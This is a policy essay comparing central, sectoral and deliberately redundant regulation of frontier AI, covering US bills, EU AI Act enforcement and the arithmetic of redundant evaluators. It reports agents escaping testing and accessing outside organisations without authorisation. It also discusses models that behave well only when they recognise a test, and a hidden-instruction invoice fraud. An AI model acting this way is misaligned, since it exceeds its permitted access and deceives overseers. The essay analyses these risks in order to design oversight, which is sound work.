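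### How the regulator would deal with other agencies

Congress has paid less attention to how the new regulator would work with the rest of the federal government. The sponsors' summary of the July FRONTIER bill describes no duty to consult bank supervisors, the FDA or any other sectoral regulator. The bill would, however, make the Commerce Secretary's emergency order the only way for any federal actor to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

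That rule would prevent agencies from fighting over jurisdiction in an emergency, but its scope is unclear. A bank supervisor could presumably still tell a bank to switch off an agent that misled customers. But if the supervisor feared that the same model was about to cause a billion dollars of damage across the payment system, a developer could argue that only Commerce had the power to act. On the day the bill was introduced, Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) described a rival proposal that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Congress could hardly pass both without changing one of them.

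Hashim and colleagues do not discuss coordination with other agencies in their comparison of the December proposals. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, does so in her framework, which the committee published in October as *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency within the Commerce Department, write safety standards in coordination with other relevant agencies. The standards would cover cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control, self-improvement and agents that escape their testing environments. No covered model could be released until an independent audit confirmed that it met them. The framework does not settle what happens if the agencies disagree.

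Legislators have agreed more readily on having a single regulator than on where to put it, and they have not always chosen Commerce. A 2024 Senate bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act* (U.S. Senate), would have put an AI Safety Review Office there. A year later, another Senate bill gave the testing of advanced systems to the Energy Department, as Nextgov reported in *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025).

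### What the states have set up

California's SB 1047 would have created a dedicated regulator, the Board of Frontier Models, according to a legislative committee's *SB 53 APCP analysis* (2025), but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. SB 53, which he signed the following year, has no such board. Since January 2026, it has required developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, generally within 15 days. The attorney general enforces the law and can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but neither office approves models before release.

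New York's RAISE Act, as amended, sends incident reports to a new office in the Department of Financial Services and leaves court action to the attorney general. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers probably chose the department because it already supervises large firms closely, enforces cybersecurity rules against them and charges them for the cost of supervision. Wills wants an AI supervisor with those skills. However, the new office has much less power over developers than the department has over banks, because developers don't need a licence that the office could revoke.

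Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026) counted three states in October with such laws, built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. These laws show that a legislature can create a single place to send reports without creating a full regulator.

### If the one regulator fails

If one regulator makes the decision, a single mistake can be enough to block a safe model or release a dangerous one. Which mistake is more likely depends largely on what happens when the regulator does nothing. Under the MONITOR Act, a model stays unreleased until the government approves it, so an understaffed office would delay safe models along with dangerous ones. Under the July FRONTIER bill, a model can be released unless the Secretary intervenes, so the same office would let dangerous models through. People who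 fear a catastrophe have reason to prefer delays, but delays would put the regulator under constant pressure to approve models faster.

The July bill is especially vulnerable to a Secretary who does not want to act. The Secretary appoints the Under Secretary and alone issues emergency orders, while the exclusivity rule keeps other federal officials from stepping in. Congress would receive each order and regular reports on the use of the power, but the summary describes no requirement to explain a refusal to act. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the bill for doing so little to set up the office. The bill first mentions the Under Secretary's position in its list of definitions. The Under Secretary can raise the computing threshold but not lower it, which would be a problem if developers learned to build dangerous models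 with less computing power.

Supporters of a single regulator can answer that a second regulator with the same facts may make the same mistake, and that courts, auditors and Congress already provide checks. The case of the Boeing 737 MAX only partly supports this answer. The FAA had certified the plane before two of them crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. After the second crash, China and the European Union grounded the plane before the United States did. Regulators with independent power to act were useful even though one agency had led on certification.

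### Capture by a few firms

The FAA had also let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. A regulator of frontier AI would be tempted to do the same, since the developers understand their models better than anyone else and pay far more than the government does. Wills accepts that supervisors may become too deferential, but argues that public service and the power to make important decisions can attract good people, and that careful design of the agency can limit the danger. His argument about attracting people seems optimistic for an agency that needs to keep its experts for years.

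The July FRONTIER bill tries to limit private auditors' conflict of interest. Auditors must show that they are independent of the industry and disclose their funding. An auditor can lose its licence if models it verified lack adequate safeguards, unless it identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. That gives auditors a reason to report problems. But the developer still chooses and pays its auditor, so the auditor also has a reason to please the developer. Using government evaluators, as in the SAFE draft, would end these payments, although evaluators who work inside a company every day may come to share its outlook.

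Capture can also mean rules that suit large firms. The Next Web reports a concern that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic can afford a heavy certification process while start-ups and open-source developers cannot. The tiers in the July bill address much of this concern, because smaller developers mostly have to publish a report on each new frontier model. Licensing every advanced model would be harder on them. A sectoral regulator can be captured too, but one that oversees only five firms has fewer companies that might offer a dissenting view.

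### Knowledge of sectors and duplicate rules

An office in Commerce would know less about medicine than the FDA does. That may not matter for many decisions, because judging whether a model could help a cyberattack takes security expertise more than medical expertise. But the July bill asks auditors to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If a model could both speed up vaccine design and help someone make a pathogen, the auditor would need to know how valuable the vaccine work was. The bill allows for expert panels, but they would advise on catastrophic risks and on auditors' licences. A standard that only limited dangerous capabilities would require much less knowledge of each sector, but it would sometimes hold back a model that would have done more good than harm.

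How much a single regulator duplicates other agencies' work depends on how far it goes beyond frontier models. Wills would confine it to the most serious risks and warns against expanding into areas that other regulators handle better. Within that limit, it would have little reason to repeat a bank supervisor's work on fair lending. Duplication is harder to avoid in cybersecurity, since Commerce and the bank supervisor may both want to know whether an attacker can take over the same model. The Center for AI Policy expected a central regulator to reduce redundant work, but the regulator can do so only if other agencies accept its results instead of asking for their own tests.

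The most likely duplication in 2027 is between the federal government and the states. If the December proposals leave stronger state laws in place, a developer may have to report the same incident to Commerce and several state offices. The event may not count as an incident under every law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (FPF) found that the June federal draft, unlike the California and New York laws, did not require actual harm and left out models that deceive their developers. The July bill added deception. A shared form would save the developer some paperwork, but as long as the definitions differ, its lawyers will have to decide separately for each government whether there is anything to report.

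## The case for a central body for models and sectoral regulators for uses

A regulator of frontier models would still have to leave banks and hospitals to other regulators, while sectoral regulators have little power over developers. The third view therefore splits the work. A central body handles risks that arise in the model, such as an ability to find flaws in other people's software, and sectoral regulators handle risks that arise in use, such as a lending agent that turns down good applicants. They also have to share information, because a fault that a bank supervisor notices may have started in the model, and the central body may find a weakness that matters most in banks.

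The main reason for the split is that it lets each agency do the work it knows. Testing a model for dangerous capabilities is useful to every industry, so one body can do it for all of them, while the agencies that know an industry stay in charge of it. EU lawmakers relied on the argument for a central body. Recital 162 of the EU AI Act, in SpringLex's copy, gives "centralised Union expertise and synergies" as the reason for supervising models at EU level.

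Another advantage is that a developer whose model is used in forty industries would answer to one office about the model, instead of sending slightly different test results to forty regulators. A bank that uses the model would still deal with its usual supervisor.

This division of oversight depends on distinguishing a model's risks from those of its uses, which is sometimes hard, and on the agencies sharing what they find.

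### How the EU AI Act divides the work

The EU AI Act is the fullest legal example of this arrangement. In *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, Marcelin (2026) calls it a "hybrid enforcement model". The Act treats general-purpose models separately from AI systems, which are roughly the working products, such as chatbots or tools for scoring loan applicants. The company that develops a model or system and puts it on the market is its provider, and an organisation that uses a system in its work is a deployer.

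Under this arrangement, a central body oversees the models. *Article 88* of the EU AI Act, reproduced by activeMind.legal, gives the European Commission exclusive power to supervise and enforce the rules on providers of general-purpose models, and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes two of the office's main powers. Article 91 lets it demand information from providers, with fines for those that don't answer or that mislead it. If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model directly, including by requesting access to the source code.

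AI systems are mostly overseen by national market surveillance authorities, which check products already on sale. Most of their work under the Act will concern high-risk systems, a legal category that covers safety components in regulated products and a list of sensitive uses, such as education and the courts. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 74*, the authority that already polices a product, such as a medical device, normally also polices the AI inside it. The national financial supervisor oversees high-risk systems that a bank uses in direct connection with its financial services. A member state may choose a different body in either case, provided it ensures coordination.

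A strict split would give a company two supervisors if it provides both the model and the system, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, even though its customers see one product. Recital 161, also in SpringLex, puts the AI Office in charge of both the model and the system "to avoid overlapping competences". The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) rewrote Article 75, which contains this rule. The AI Office now has exclusive competence over such systems, including those whose model and system come from different companies in the same corporate group. It has the same competence over AI systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine.

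Under several exceptions, national authorities supervise AI systems even when the same company developed both the system and its underlying model. The exceptions cover AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, as well as certain systems that police, border authorities and financial institutions provide. If a developer sold a medical device built on its own model, the medical device authority would still supervise the device.

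| What needs supervising | Who supervises it under the amended Act |
|---|---|
| A general-purpose model | AI Office |
| A developer's own chatbot, built on its own model | AI Office |
| Another company's app, built on the same model | National market surveillance authority |
| An AI system inside a very large online platform | AI Office |
| A bank's high-risk system for its financial services | Usually the national financial supervisor |
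| AI in a medical device | Usually the national authority for medical devices |

The AI Office's authority over systems covers their providers, but covers deployers only if they belong to the same corporate group as the provider. If an employer uses a developer's chatbot to screen job applicants, the AI Office supervises the developer and a national authority supervises the employer.

### Whether the Digital Omnibus moved authority to the centre

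The 2026 regulation is known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, Parliament and the Council adopted it in June 2026, and the AI Office's new competence took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline.

The Omnibus moved authority to the centre for developers' own products and for the big platforms. The original Act had already given the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority where one provider made both the model and the system. The Omnibus made the office's competence exclusive, widened it to corporate groups and platforms, and spelled out how it would work. The AI Office can now enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records and seal its offices during an inspection. It can charge a company that breaks the rules for the cost of supervision, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income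 or turnover until the company complies.

Elsewhere the Omnibus moved authority towards the sectors. It took machinery out of the main body of the AI Act, and the Commission must instead write AI requirements into the separate law on machines. By August 2027 the Commission must also specify where other product laws protect people at least as well as the AI Act, so that those laws can apply in place of parts of the Act. Manufacturers had complained of having to comply twice. These changes fit the theory behind the split, since people who know about factories should judge the risk of a robot arm hitting a worker.

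The Omnibus also postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which make up most of what sectoral and national authorities will enforce. The rules for sensitive uses now start on 2 December 2027 and those for regulated products on 2 August 2028. The regulation's stated reasons are that technical standards and national authorities were not ready on time. Until the rules start, the EU offers some evidence about how a central body handles models, but little about how that body works with sectoral and national authorities.

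### Requests for help, and the AI Board

A national authority may be unable to judge a high-risk system without more information about the model it is built on. If the provider won't provide it, the authority can send a reasoned request to the AI Office, which must supply whatever it considers relevant within 30 days, according to the text of Article 75 published by DATUREX. Under Article 88, a national authority can also ask the Commission to use its powers over the model.

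The Omnibus added a procedure for systems that only the AI Office may supervise. If a German authority suspects that a developer's own chatbot breaks the Act, it can send the AI Office a request that names the company, describes the facts and explains its suspicion. The AI Office must take "utmost account" of the request and reply within four months with a plan to act or reasons for not acting. If the AI Office refuses to act, the German authority cannot enforce the AI Act against the developer itself, although other bodies keep their powers under other laws, such as data protection.

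As the central body, the AI Office must also share information with national authorities. It must pass on reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems it supervises to the authority in the provider's home country, and must notify a national authority before restricting or recalling a system in that authority's market. When national authorities examine banks' AI, they should tell the European Central Bank about anything relevant to its own supervision. National authorities and the Commission can also propose joint investigations of high-risk systems that present a serious risk in two or more countries.

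These duties are firmer than any in Britain, where regulators cooperate mainly through a voluntary forum. The duties' deadlines suit the slow work of deciding whether a product complies with the law, but they would be far too long for dealing with an agent that is breaking into computers, unless officials phoned each other.

The European AI Board is meant to keep the member states consistent. It has one representative from each member state, with the AI Office and the EU's data protection supervisor as observers. Marcelin cites researchers who describe its tasks as limited to advice and coordination. It can help national authorities interpret a rule the same way, but it cannot order the AI Office to take up a case or make a reluctant member state hire inspectors.

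### The first months of enforcement

The rules on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's guide to enforcement.

The AI Office started quickly. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, and he had found the office very cooperative until then. Now it expected companies to have their documentation ready, and it asked extra questions of those whose models the Act classes as posing systemic risk. It also opened channels for complaints from the public, whistleblowers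 and companies that build on other people's models. These companies could be especially useful to a central body because they see how a model behaves in products that the AI Office does not inspect.

The EU sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The requests followed several hacking incidents that involved models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reported that they were a preliminary step before any formal investigation. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, reminded developers that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that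 the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over particular incidents before.

In October the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, said that the AI Office had asked about security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews, connects the requests to two incidents. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The office had first reviewed documents the companies volunteered and found them insufficient.

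These incidents were close to ideal cases for a central body because the trouble began at the developer. Yet Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape during testing, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers contest the Act's reach. One likely difficulty is that Article 2 applies the Act to providers "placing on the market" a general-purpose model (reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A developer can argue that a model still in testing is not on the market. If that argument succeeds, the law will be too narrow for such incidents, even though the EU chose the right agency to handle them.

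The AI Office has also been criticized for being slow. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face intrusion from a company's blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports criticism in Europe of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. Only 40 of the office's 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe.

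### One national authority or many

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate their authorities. Marcelin found that in March 2026, seven months after the deadline, the Commission's list of national contact points had entries for eight of the 27. The AI Office and companies therefore had no listed contact in the other 19, though some of those countries may already have chosen their authorities. On 6 August, days after the AI Office gained its powers over models, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark had still not designated a national supervisor, which left Danes without a national route for complaints.

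The Act lets each country decide much of how it organizes oversight. Germany's draft law of September 2025 gave the leading role to the Federal Network Agency, which already regulates telecommunications, energy and railways. The agency would supervise AI systems that no other body covers and act as the contact point for Brussels, but the financial regulator would supervise AI in banks, and existing product authorities would remain responsible for the products they already regulate. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, report that the draft proposed 100 full-time staff for the national body.

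In September 2025 Ireland's government named fifteen authorities to share oversight of AI, including the central bank, the data protection commission and the regulator of medicines and medical devices. It also planned a national AI office to coordinate them and serve as the contact point.

Under the German plan, it is easier to build one team of engineers, and a company with an unusual product knows where to go first. The Irish plan keeps more decisions with people who know the industry, but a small authority among the fifteen might see only a few AI cases a year, which would hardly justify hiring a specialist. Much depends on whether the coordinating office can lend out experts. The difference between the two countries is smaller than it looks, because under the Act banks and regulated products tend to go to their existing supervisors.

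Enforcement could easily become uneven when one country has fifteen authorities and the next has a different arrangement. Marcelin reports that researchers worry about this because the Act still relies mainly on national enforcement, despite the AI Office. A company selling a hiring tool across Europe may get close attention in one country and none in another. Central oversight avoids this problem for models, because a model has the same supervisor wherever in the EU people use it.

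### Brazil's proposed coordinating authority

Brazil's main AI bill, number 2338 of 2023, would create a national system for AI regulation coordinated by the data protection authority, the ANPD. Sectoral regulators would make and enforce the rules for AI in their own fields, while the ANPD would issue general rules and represent Brazil abroad. A permanent council would bring the regulators together.

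The ANPD would have full regulatory power over AI in industries without their own regulator. This would address the weakness Birtwistle found in Britain, where no specific body oversees AI in recruitment. The EU reaches a similar result by requiring every member state to have a market surveillance authority.

The Brazilian plan has no close equivalent of the AI Office's exclusive power over models. Its central body mainly coordinates the sectoral regulators and covers areas that fall outside their remits. This is reasonable for a country without a frontier developer, where most of the decisions officials can influence are about use. The plan would be less effective against a dangerous capability in a foreign model, unless the ANPD acquired the expertise and legal power to question the developer.

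The Senate passed the bill in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, which set up a special committee the following year. The plan is an example of how a legislature might combine a coordinator with sectoral regulators, but there is no evidence yet of how they would work together.

### How agents strain the division

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the EU AI Act is poorly suited to AI agents because lawmakers assumed that officials could trace a risk to a particular model or system, assess it at a fixed time and assign it to a known company. Their legal analysis of the Act and its code of practice identifies structural weaknesses but does not measure how often they cause trouble.

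Suppose an Irish start-up sells an office agent built on an American developer's model. A German firm connects the agent to its email and to a payment service, and the agent sends money to a fraudster who hid instructions in an invoice. The model should perhaps have resisted the instructions, the start-up could have required a human to approve payments, and the German firm may have given the agent too much access. The AI Office supervises the model, and national authorities supervise the start-up and the German firm. Nobody supervises the payment service under the Act unless it also provides a model or a system.

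Gardhouse and colleagues call this a "many-hands problem", in which no participant has all the information. Providers of high-risk systems and of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents when they can establish a causal link to their product. But with an agent, the cause may lie in a combination of model, tools and permissions, and each company holds only part of the evidence. If the start-up did investigate, the Act would not specifically require it to report its findings. The code of practice sets a higher standard for the developer.

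The office agent may not even count as high-risk. The Act classifies a system largely by its intended purpose, which is hard to apply to an agent meant to do whatever the user asks. Gardhouse and colleagues cite an expert study of 106 uses of AI in which nearly 40% had no clear classification. Their example is an agent that trains employees on the job, which might or might not fall under the rules for vocational education. If it does not, the national authority has far fewer duties to enforce. Regulators also receive much of their information before a product goes on sale, but an agent's risks can change as soon as somebody gives it a new tool.

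Defenders of the division can reply that the Omnibus has already removed the split for many of the most widely used agents. When a developer sells an agent built on its own model, the AI Office generally supervises both and receives any serious incident reports that the Act requires from the provider. A national authority that supervises an agent built on another company's model can ask the AI Office about the model. Merging the agencies would not establish what caused an incident, because the evidence would still be spread across several companies. Gardhouse and colleagues themselves suggest, as a starting point, pooling the information that the Act already collects in the AI Office or another central body. That would change who sees the reports but leave most enforcement powers where they are.

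This reply is convincing for agents that come from the developer. It is weaker for the Irish start-up's agent, which would still have at least three supervisors if the AI Office, Ireland and Germany all got involved. The special incident channel to the AI Office covers only high-risk systems that the Office supervises, and the main rules for high-risk systems don't start until December 2027. Pooling reports would help officials notice that agents in several countries were failing in the same way, but only if companies had to report those failures. Rearranging the agencies would not bring the payment service under supervision, because it has no duties under the Act for them to enforce.

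## The case for keeping several agencies in charge on purpose

A second agency that runs its own tests might find a dangerous capability that the first one missed, which is a reason to require two agencies to do the same work. Most plans for dividing oversight try to prevent this duplication.

The political scientist Martin Landau made the general argument for redundancy in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). He opens with an airliner that landed safely despite a damaged rudder. The pilot told him he had used other features of the aircraft to make up for it. Landau concluded that airliners are reliable because they are "very redundant", with more than one way of doing what matters. He thought the same could be true of government, where reformers tended to treat duplication as waste. Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the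 height of folly* (2021) quotes his warning that an organisation with only the minimum number of parts could not detect error. If only one office tests an AI model, it has no other results to compare with its own.

Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, traces this idea from engineering to the mathematician John von Neumann, who in the 1950s was trying to build a dependable computer from thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes. He proposed giving the same data to several identical machines and accepting the majority's answer, so that the whole could be more reliable than any of its parts. In Freeman and Rossi's example with agencies, if the offshore drilling regulator fails to enforce its safety standards on a rig, a Coast Guard inspection may still find the fault.

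### The arithmetic of extra reviewers

Suppose that three agencies review a model and each misses a dangerous capability 20% of the time. (All the inputs in these calculations are illustrative, not estimates of how good real evaluators are.) If their mistakes are independent, one agency's mistake makes another's no more likely. With m as the chance that one agency misses, the chance that all three miss is:

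m³ = 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%

Three mediocre reviewers would therefore do slightly better than one excellent reviewer who missed only 1% of dangerous capabilities.

Now suppose that half of each agency's failure rate comes from a shared cause, such as all three using the same tests. Then 10% of the time they all miss together. The rest of the time each agency misses independently with probability q. To keep each agency's total at 20%, q must be about 0.11, because 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.11 ≈ 0.2. With s as the chance of the shared failure, the chance that all three miss is:

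s + (1 − s) × q³ = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.11³ ≈ 0.101, or about 10%

That is more than twelve times the earlier figure. The third agency also adds very little, since two agencies would miss about 11% of the time. A government in this position would gain more by getting one agency to change its tests than by adding a fourth.

Aircraft and rocket parts meant to back each other up have failed together in ways that engineers thought practically impossible. In 1982 a British Airways 747 lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean. According to Downer, the industry had considered this so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat the warning as an instrument fault. Volcanic ash had clogged every engine, and they restarted only after the plane had dropped out of the ash cloud. In 1996 the guidance computer of the Ariane 5 rocket shut down when its software produced a number too big for the system to handle.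 An identical backup took over, hit the same error and shut down a few milliseconds later.

Two agencies that run the same tests can miss the same problems, just as Ariane 5's two computers failed together because they ran the same software. The agencies can fix this by writing different tests. It is harder to guard against a single cause that defeats every safeguard at once, as volcanic ash can stop all of an aircraft's engines. A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test could fool several agencies, even if their tests had nothing in common except being recognisable.

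An extra reviewer helps less when it can fail for the same reasons as the others, but it usually still helps. Paté‐Cornell, Dillon and Guikema (2004), in *On the Limitations of Redundancies in the Improvement of System Reliability*, note that backup parts rarely fail independently, but adding one generally still makes a system less likely to fail.

Extra reviewers also raise more false alarms. Suppose that any one of the three agencies can block a release, and that each wrongly objects to a safe model 10% of the time. With f as that rate, and with independent objections, the chance that at least one agency blocks a safe model is:

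1 − (1 − f)³ = 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, or about 27%

Requiring two of the three to object, as in von Neumann's majority vote, cuts the false alarms but gives up much of the protection.

| Who can block a release | Chance of releasing a dangerous model, if misses are independent | The same, if half of each agency's misses have a shared cause | Chance of blocking a safe model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single agency | 20% | 20% | 10% |
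| Any one of three agencies | 0.8% | 10% | 27% |
| Any two of three agencies | 10% | 13% | 3% |

The value of the any-one rule depends on how many models are dangerous and how long a mistaken block lasts. If two models in every hundred were dangerous, moving from one agency to three independent ones would stop about 0.4 more dangerous releases per hundred models and block about 17 more safe ones, or more than 40 safe models for each dangerous one. That tradeoff may be acceptable if a dangerous release could kill thousands of people and a mistaken block lasts two weeks, but it would be very hard to defend if the blocks were permanent.

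A milder rule would let any agency require a review without giving it a veto. Someone would then have to decide which agency was right, and that person could be wrong too. Downer makes this point about backup systems in general, which need a way to tell which part has failed. For example, a Boeing 737 crashed near Kegworth, England, in 1989 after one of its two engines was damaged and the pilot shut down the other by mistake.

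### Competition as a way to control agencies

Landau worried about honest mistakes, while the law professor Jacob Gersen is more concerned with agencies that don't try hard enough or that pursue their own aims. An agency usually knows more about its subject than the legislature does, so the legislature can't easily tell whether the agency is doing a good job. *Designing Agencies* (Gersen 2011) argues that overlapping authority can help. Congress can give two agencies the same job and, if only one of them invests in expertise, later give that one exclusive authority. That prospect gives both agencies a reason to invest.

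Competing agencies can also report on each other, which Freeman and Rossi describe as a system of "fire alarms" that saves Congress some of the work of monitoring them. This would be useful for frontier models because very few outsiders see a model before release. If one office tested a model for two days and found nothing, members of Congress would have little basis for asking whether two days was enough, but a second office with the same access would know.

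The effect of competition between agencies depends heavily on what they compete for. In Gersen's scheme, they compete for the legislature's approval. If developers could choose their evaluator, much as American banks have been able to choose their supervisor, the agencies might compete by being lenient. Gersen also accepts that sharing a job can make it harder to tell which agency deserves the credit or blame, and Congress can't reward the right agency without knowing which one that is.

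*A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting 2003) uses game theory to model how a legislature or other political superior decides how many agencies should handle a task. The agencies have their own policy preferences and choose what to do or how hard to work. Extra agencies can help when the agencies' preferences differ from the legislature's. They help less if even one agency's preferences are close to the legislature's, and they can be unnecessary if the legislature can end an agency's authority over the task.

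By this reasoning, a second agency overseeing frontier AI is most valuable when lawmakers distrust the first. A Congress worried about catastrophe might have good reason to add one if the existing agency also had to promote the AI industry, but less reason if that agency already shared Congress's priorities.

Overlap can also make it harder or easier for an interest group to capture the regulators, depending on which agencies can block what. In *The More the Merrier*, a response to Freeman and Rossi, Biber points out that a group that wants to stop an activity needs to win over only one agency if that agency has a veto. So if each of three agencies could block a model, a developer would have to win over all three to get a dangerous model released, but a competitor could delay the model by winning over just one. Biber thinks the value of overlap depends heavily on whether the agencies cooperate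 or compete, how well their goals fit together, which professions dominate their staff and what political pressure they are under.

### When each agency relies on the others

The calculations above assume that agencies work just as hard when others are doing the same job, but they may not. Ting finds that collective action problems can make several agencies less effective than one.

A much simpler game than Ting's, known as the volunteer's dilemma, shows how this can happen. Suppose that every agency values the discovery of a dangerous capability at 10 units, whoever makes it, and that a thorough test costs 3 units and always works. An agency on its own will run the test. If there are two, each would rather the other paid. In the equilibrium where they behave alike, each skips the test with a probability that makes testing and skipping equally attractive. For n agencies, the chance that nobody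 tests is:

(cost ÷ value)^(n ÷ (n − 1))

With two agencies this is 0.3², or 9%, and with three it is 0.3^1.5, or about 16%. Adding agencies makes the public less safe in this game, even though they all want the danger found. The result would change if each agency cared about making the discovery itself, the motive Gersen's competition relies on.

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear facilities. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could backfire for three reasons. Any new guard might be working for the attackers, and one insider can be enough to defeat the whole force. Guards may also shirk because they expect their colleagues to act. And managers who feel safer may take more risks. Similarly, an AI developer might cut back its own testing because three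 agencies were going to check the model anyway.

Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, simulated all three mechanisms. In the simulation, insiders could make security worse as the guard force grew, and shirking wasted guards and made the insider problem worse. Overconfidence did not backfire by itself, but it left the system more exposed to insiders. A simulation can show that the argument is consistent, but not how often these problems occur.

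The size of the effects matters more than whether they exist. In Sagan's example of shirking, one guard is 75% effective, and each extra guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If any one guard can stop an attack, two guards succeed about 84% of the time and five only about 56%. With six, each guard's effectiveness falls to zero. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004), a reply to Sagan, changes one assumption: each extra guard reduces the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current level, not by 15 points. The chance of stopping an attack then peaks at about 92% with five guards and declines slowly after that. If the reduction is only 5%, the chance rises to nearly 100% and stays there for any plausible number of guards.

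Bunn found no public data to settle which curve is right, and nobody can assume one for AI evaluators. But Bunn's seems more plausible than Sagan's, because a little shirking is easier to believe than a complete collapse. Yellman (2006) likewise argues in *Redundancy in Designs* that an earlier article in the same journal overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy.

Agencies can also openly leave a job to another agency. Jason Marisam, writing in the Administrative Law Review (2011), studied what he calls duplicative delegations, where separate legal provisions can reasonably be read as giving the same authority to different agencies. He thinks that most of them are unplanned, and that one agency usually gives way by reading its powers narrowly or deciding not to use them.

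In one of his examples, the EPA and the Atomic Energy Commission both claimed authority over radioactive emissions from nuclear facilities. The White House budget office brokered an agreement that let the commission set the limits. An advocacy group sued to make the EPA act because people saw the EPA as the stricter regulator. In 1976 the Supreme Court in effect upheld the agreement by reading the word "pollutant" narrowly. The statutes could have given the public two reviewers, but it ended up with only the commission, which the group trusted less than the EPA.

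Marisam concludes that redundancy and competition between agencies are generally not worth their cost. His evidence mostly concerns unplanned overlap, so it is weaker evidence against a law that deliberately requires two agencies to do the same review. Such a law could stop the agencies from deferring to each other, but it would not reduce the cost of the second review.

### Conditions for frontier models

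A second agency is worth having only if its mistakes are reasonably independent of the first agency's and it does the oversight work. In practice, this requires four things.

The agencies need separate tests, because two offices that hire the same contractor or run the same published set of questions are likely to miss the same capabilities. They can still learn from each other if each records its conclusions before seeing the other's.

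The agencies also need separate access to the model. If the second agency receives only the first agency's report, it will probably repeat the first one's mistakes. But separate access adds to the risk of a leak, much as Sagan's extra guard adds risk. If each agency had a 1% chance of a leak, the chance of a leak from at least one of three agencies would be nearly 3%. Testing on the developer's own computers would reduce this risk, but the agencies would then depend on the developer for a working connection and a genuine copy of the model.

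Agencies with different missions are more likely to notice different things. An intelligence agency might ask what a hostile government could do with a model, while a health agency might ask whether an amateur could use it to make a pathogen. But if their missions don't overlap at all, each agency is the only reviewer of its own subject and the redundancy disappears, so at least some dangerous capabilities have to be the responsibility of more than one agency.

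Finally, neither agency should be able to leave the decision to the other. A statute could require each to reach its own finding by a deadline and explain it in writing. This would prevent an arrangement like the one over nuclear emissions, though an agency could still base its finding on a perfunctory test.

Bunn suggests collecting data from mock attacks on nuclear plants to find out whether guards shirk. Governments could test evaluators similarly by giving each agency a model deliberately trained to hide a dangerous ability. The results would show how often each agency misses the ability and how often they all miss the same one. Knowing how often they all fail together would help more than any theory in deciding whether another agency is worth paying for.

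Staff may be the main constraint. When American nuclear plants had to expand their security after 2001, interviews with guards suggested that some plants overworked their existing guards and lowered their hiring standards. People who can test AI models are in short supply, so three agencies could easily end up with three weak teams. The case for a second evaluator is therefore strongest for the few capabilities that could cause a catastrophe, and much weaker for other capabilities.

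### The burden on developers

Developers would have to answer similar questions several times and lend engineers to several teams of evaluators. Some evidence from another field suggests that this is expensive. In *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues found that contractors' compliance costs in Chinese public-private partnerships rose with bureaucratic redundancy, though not linearly.

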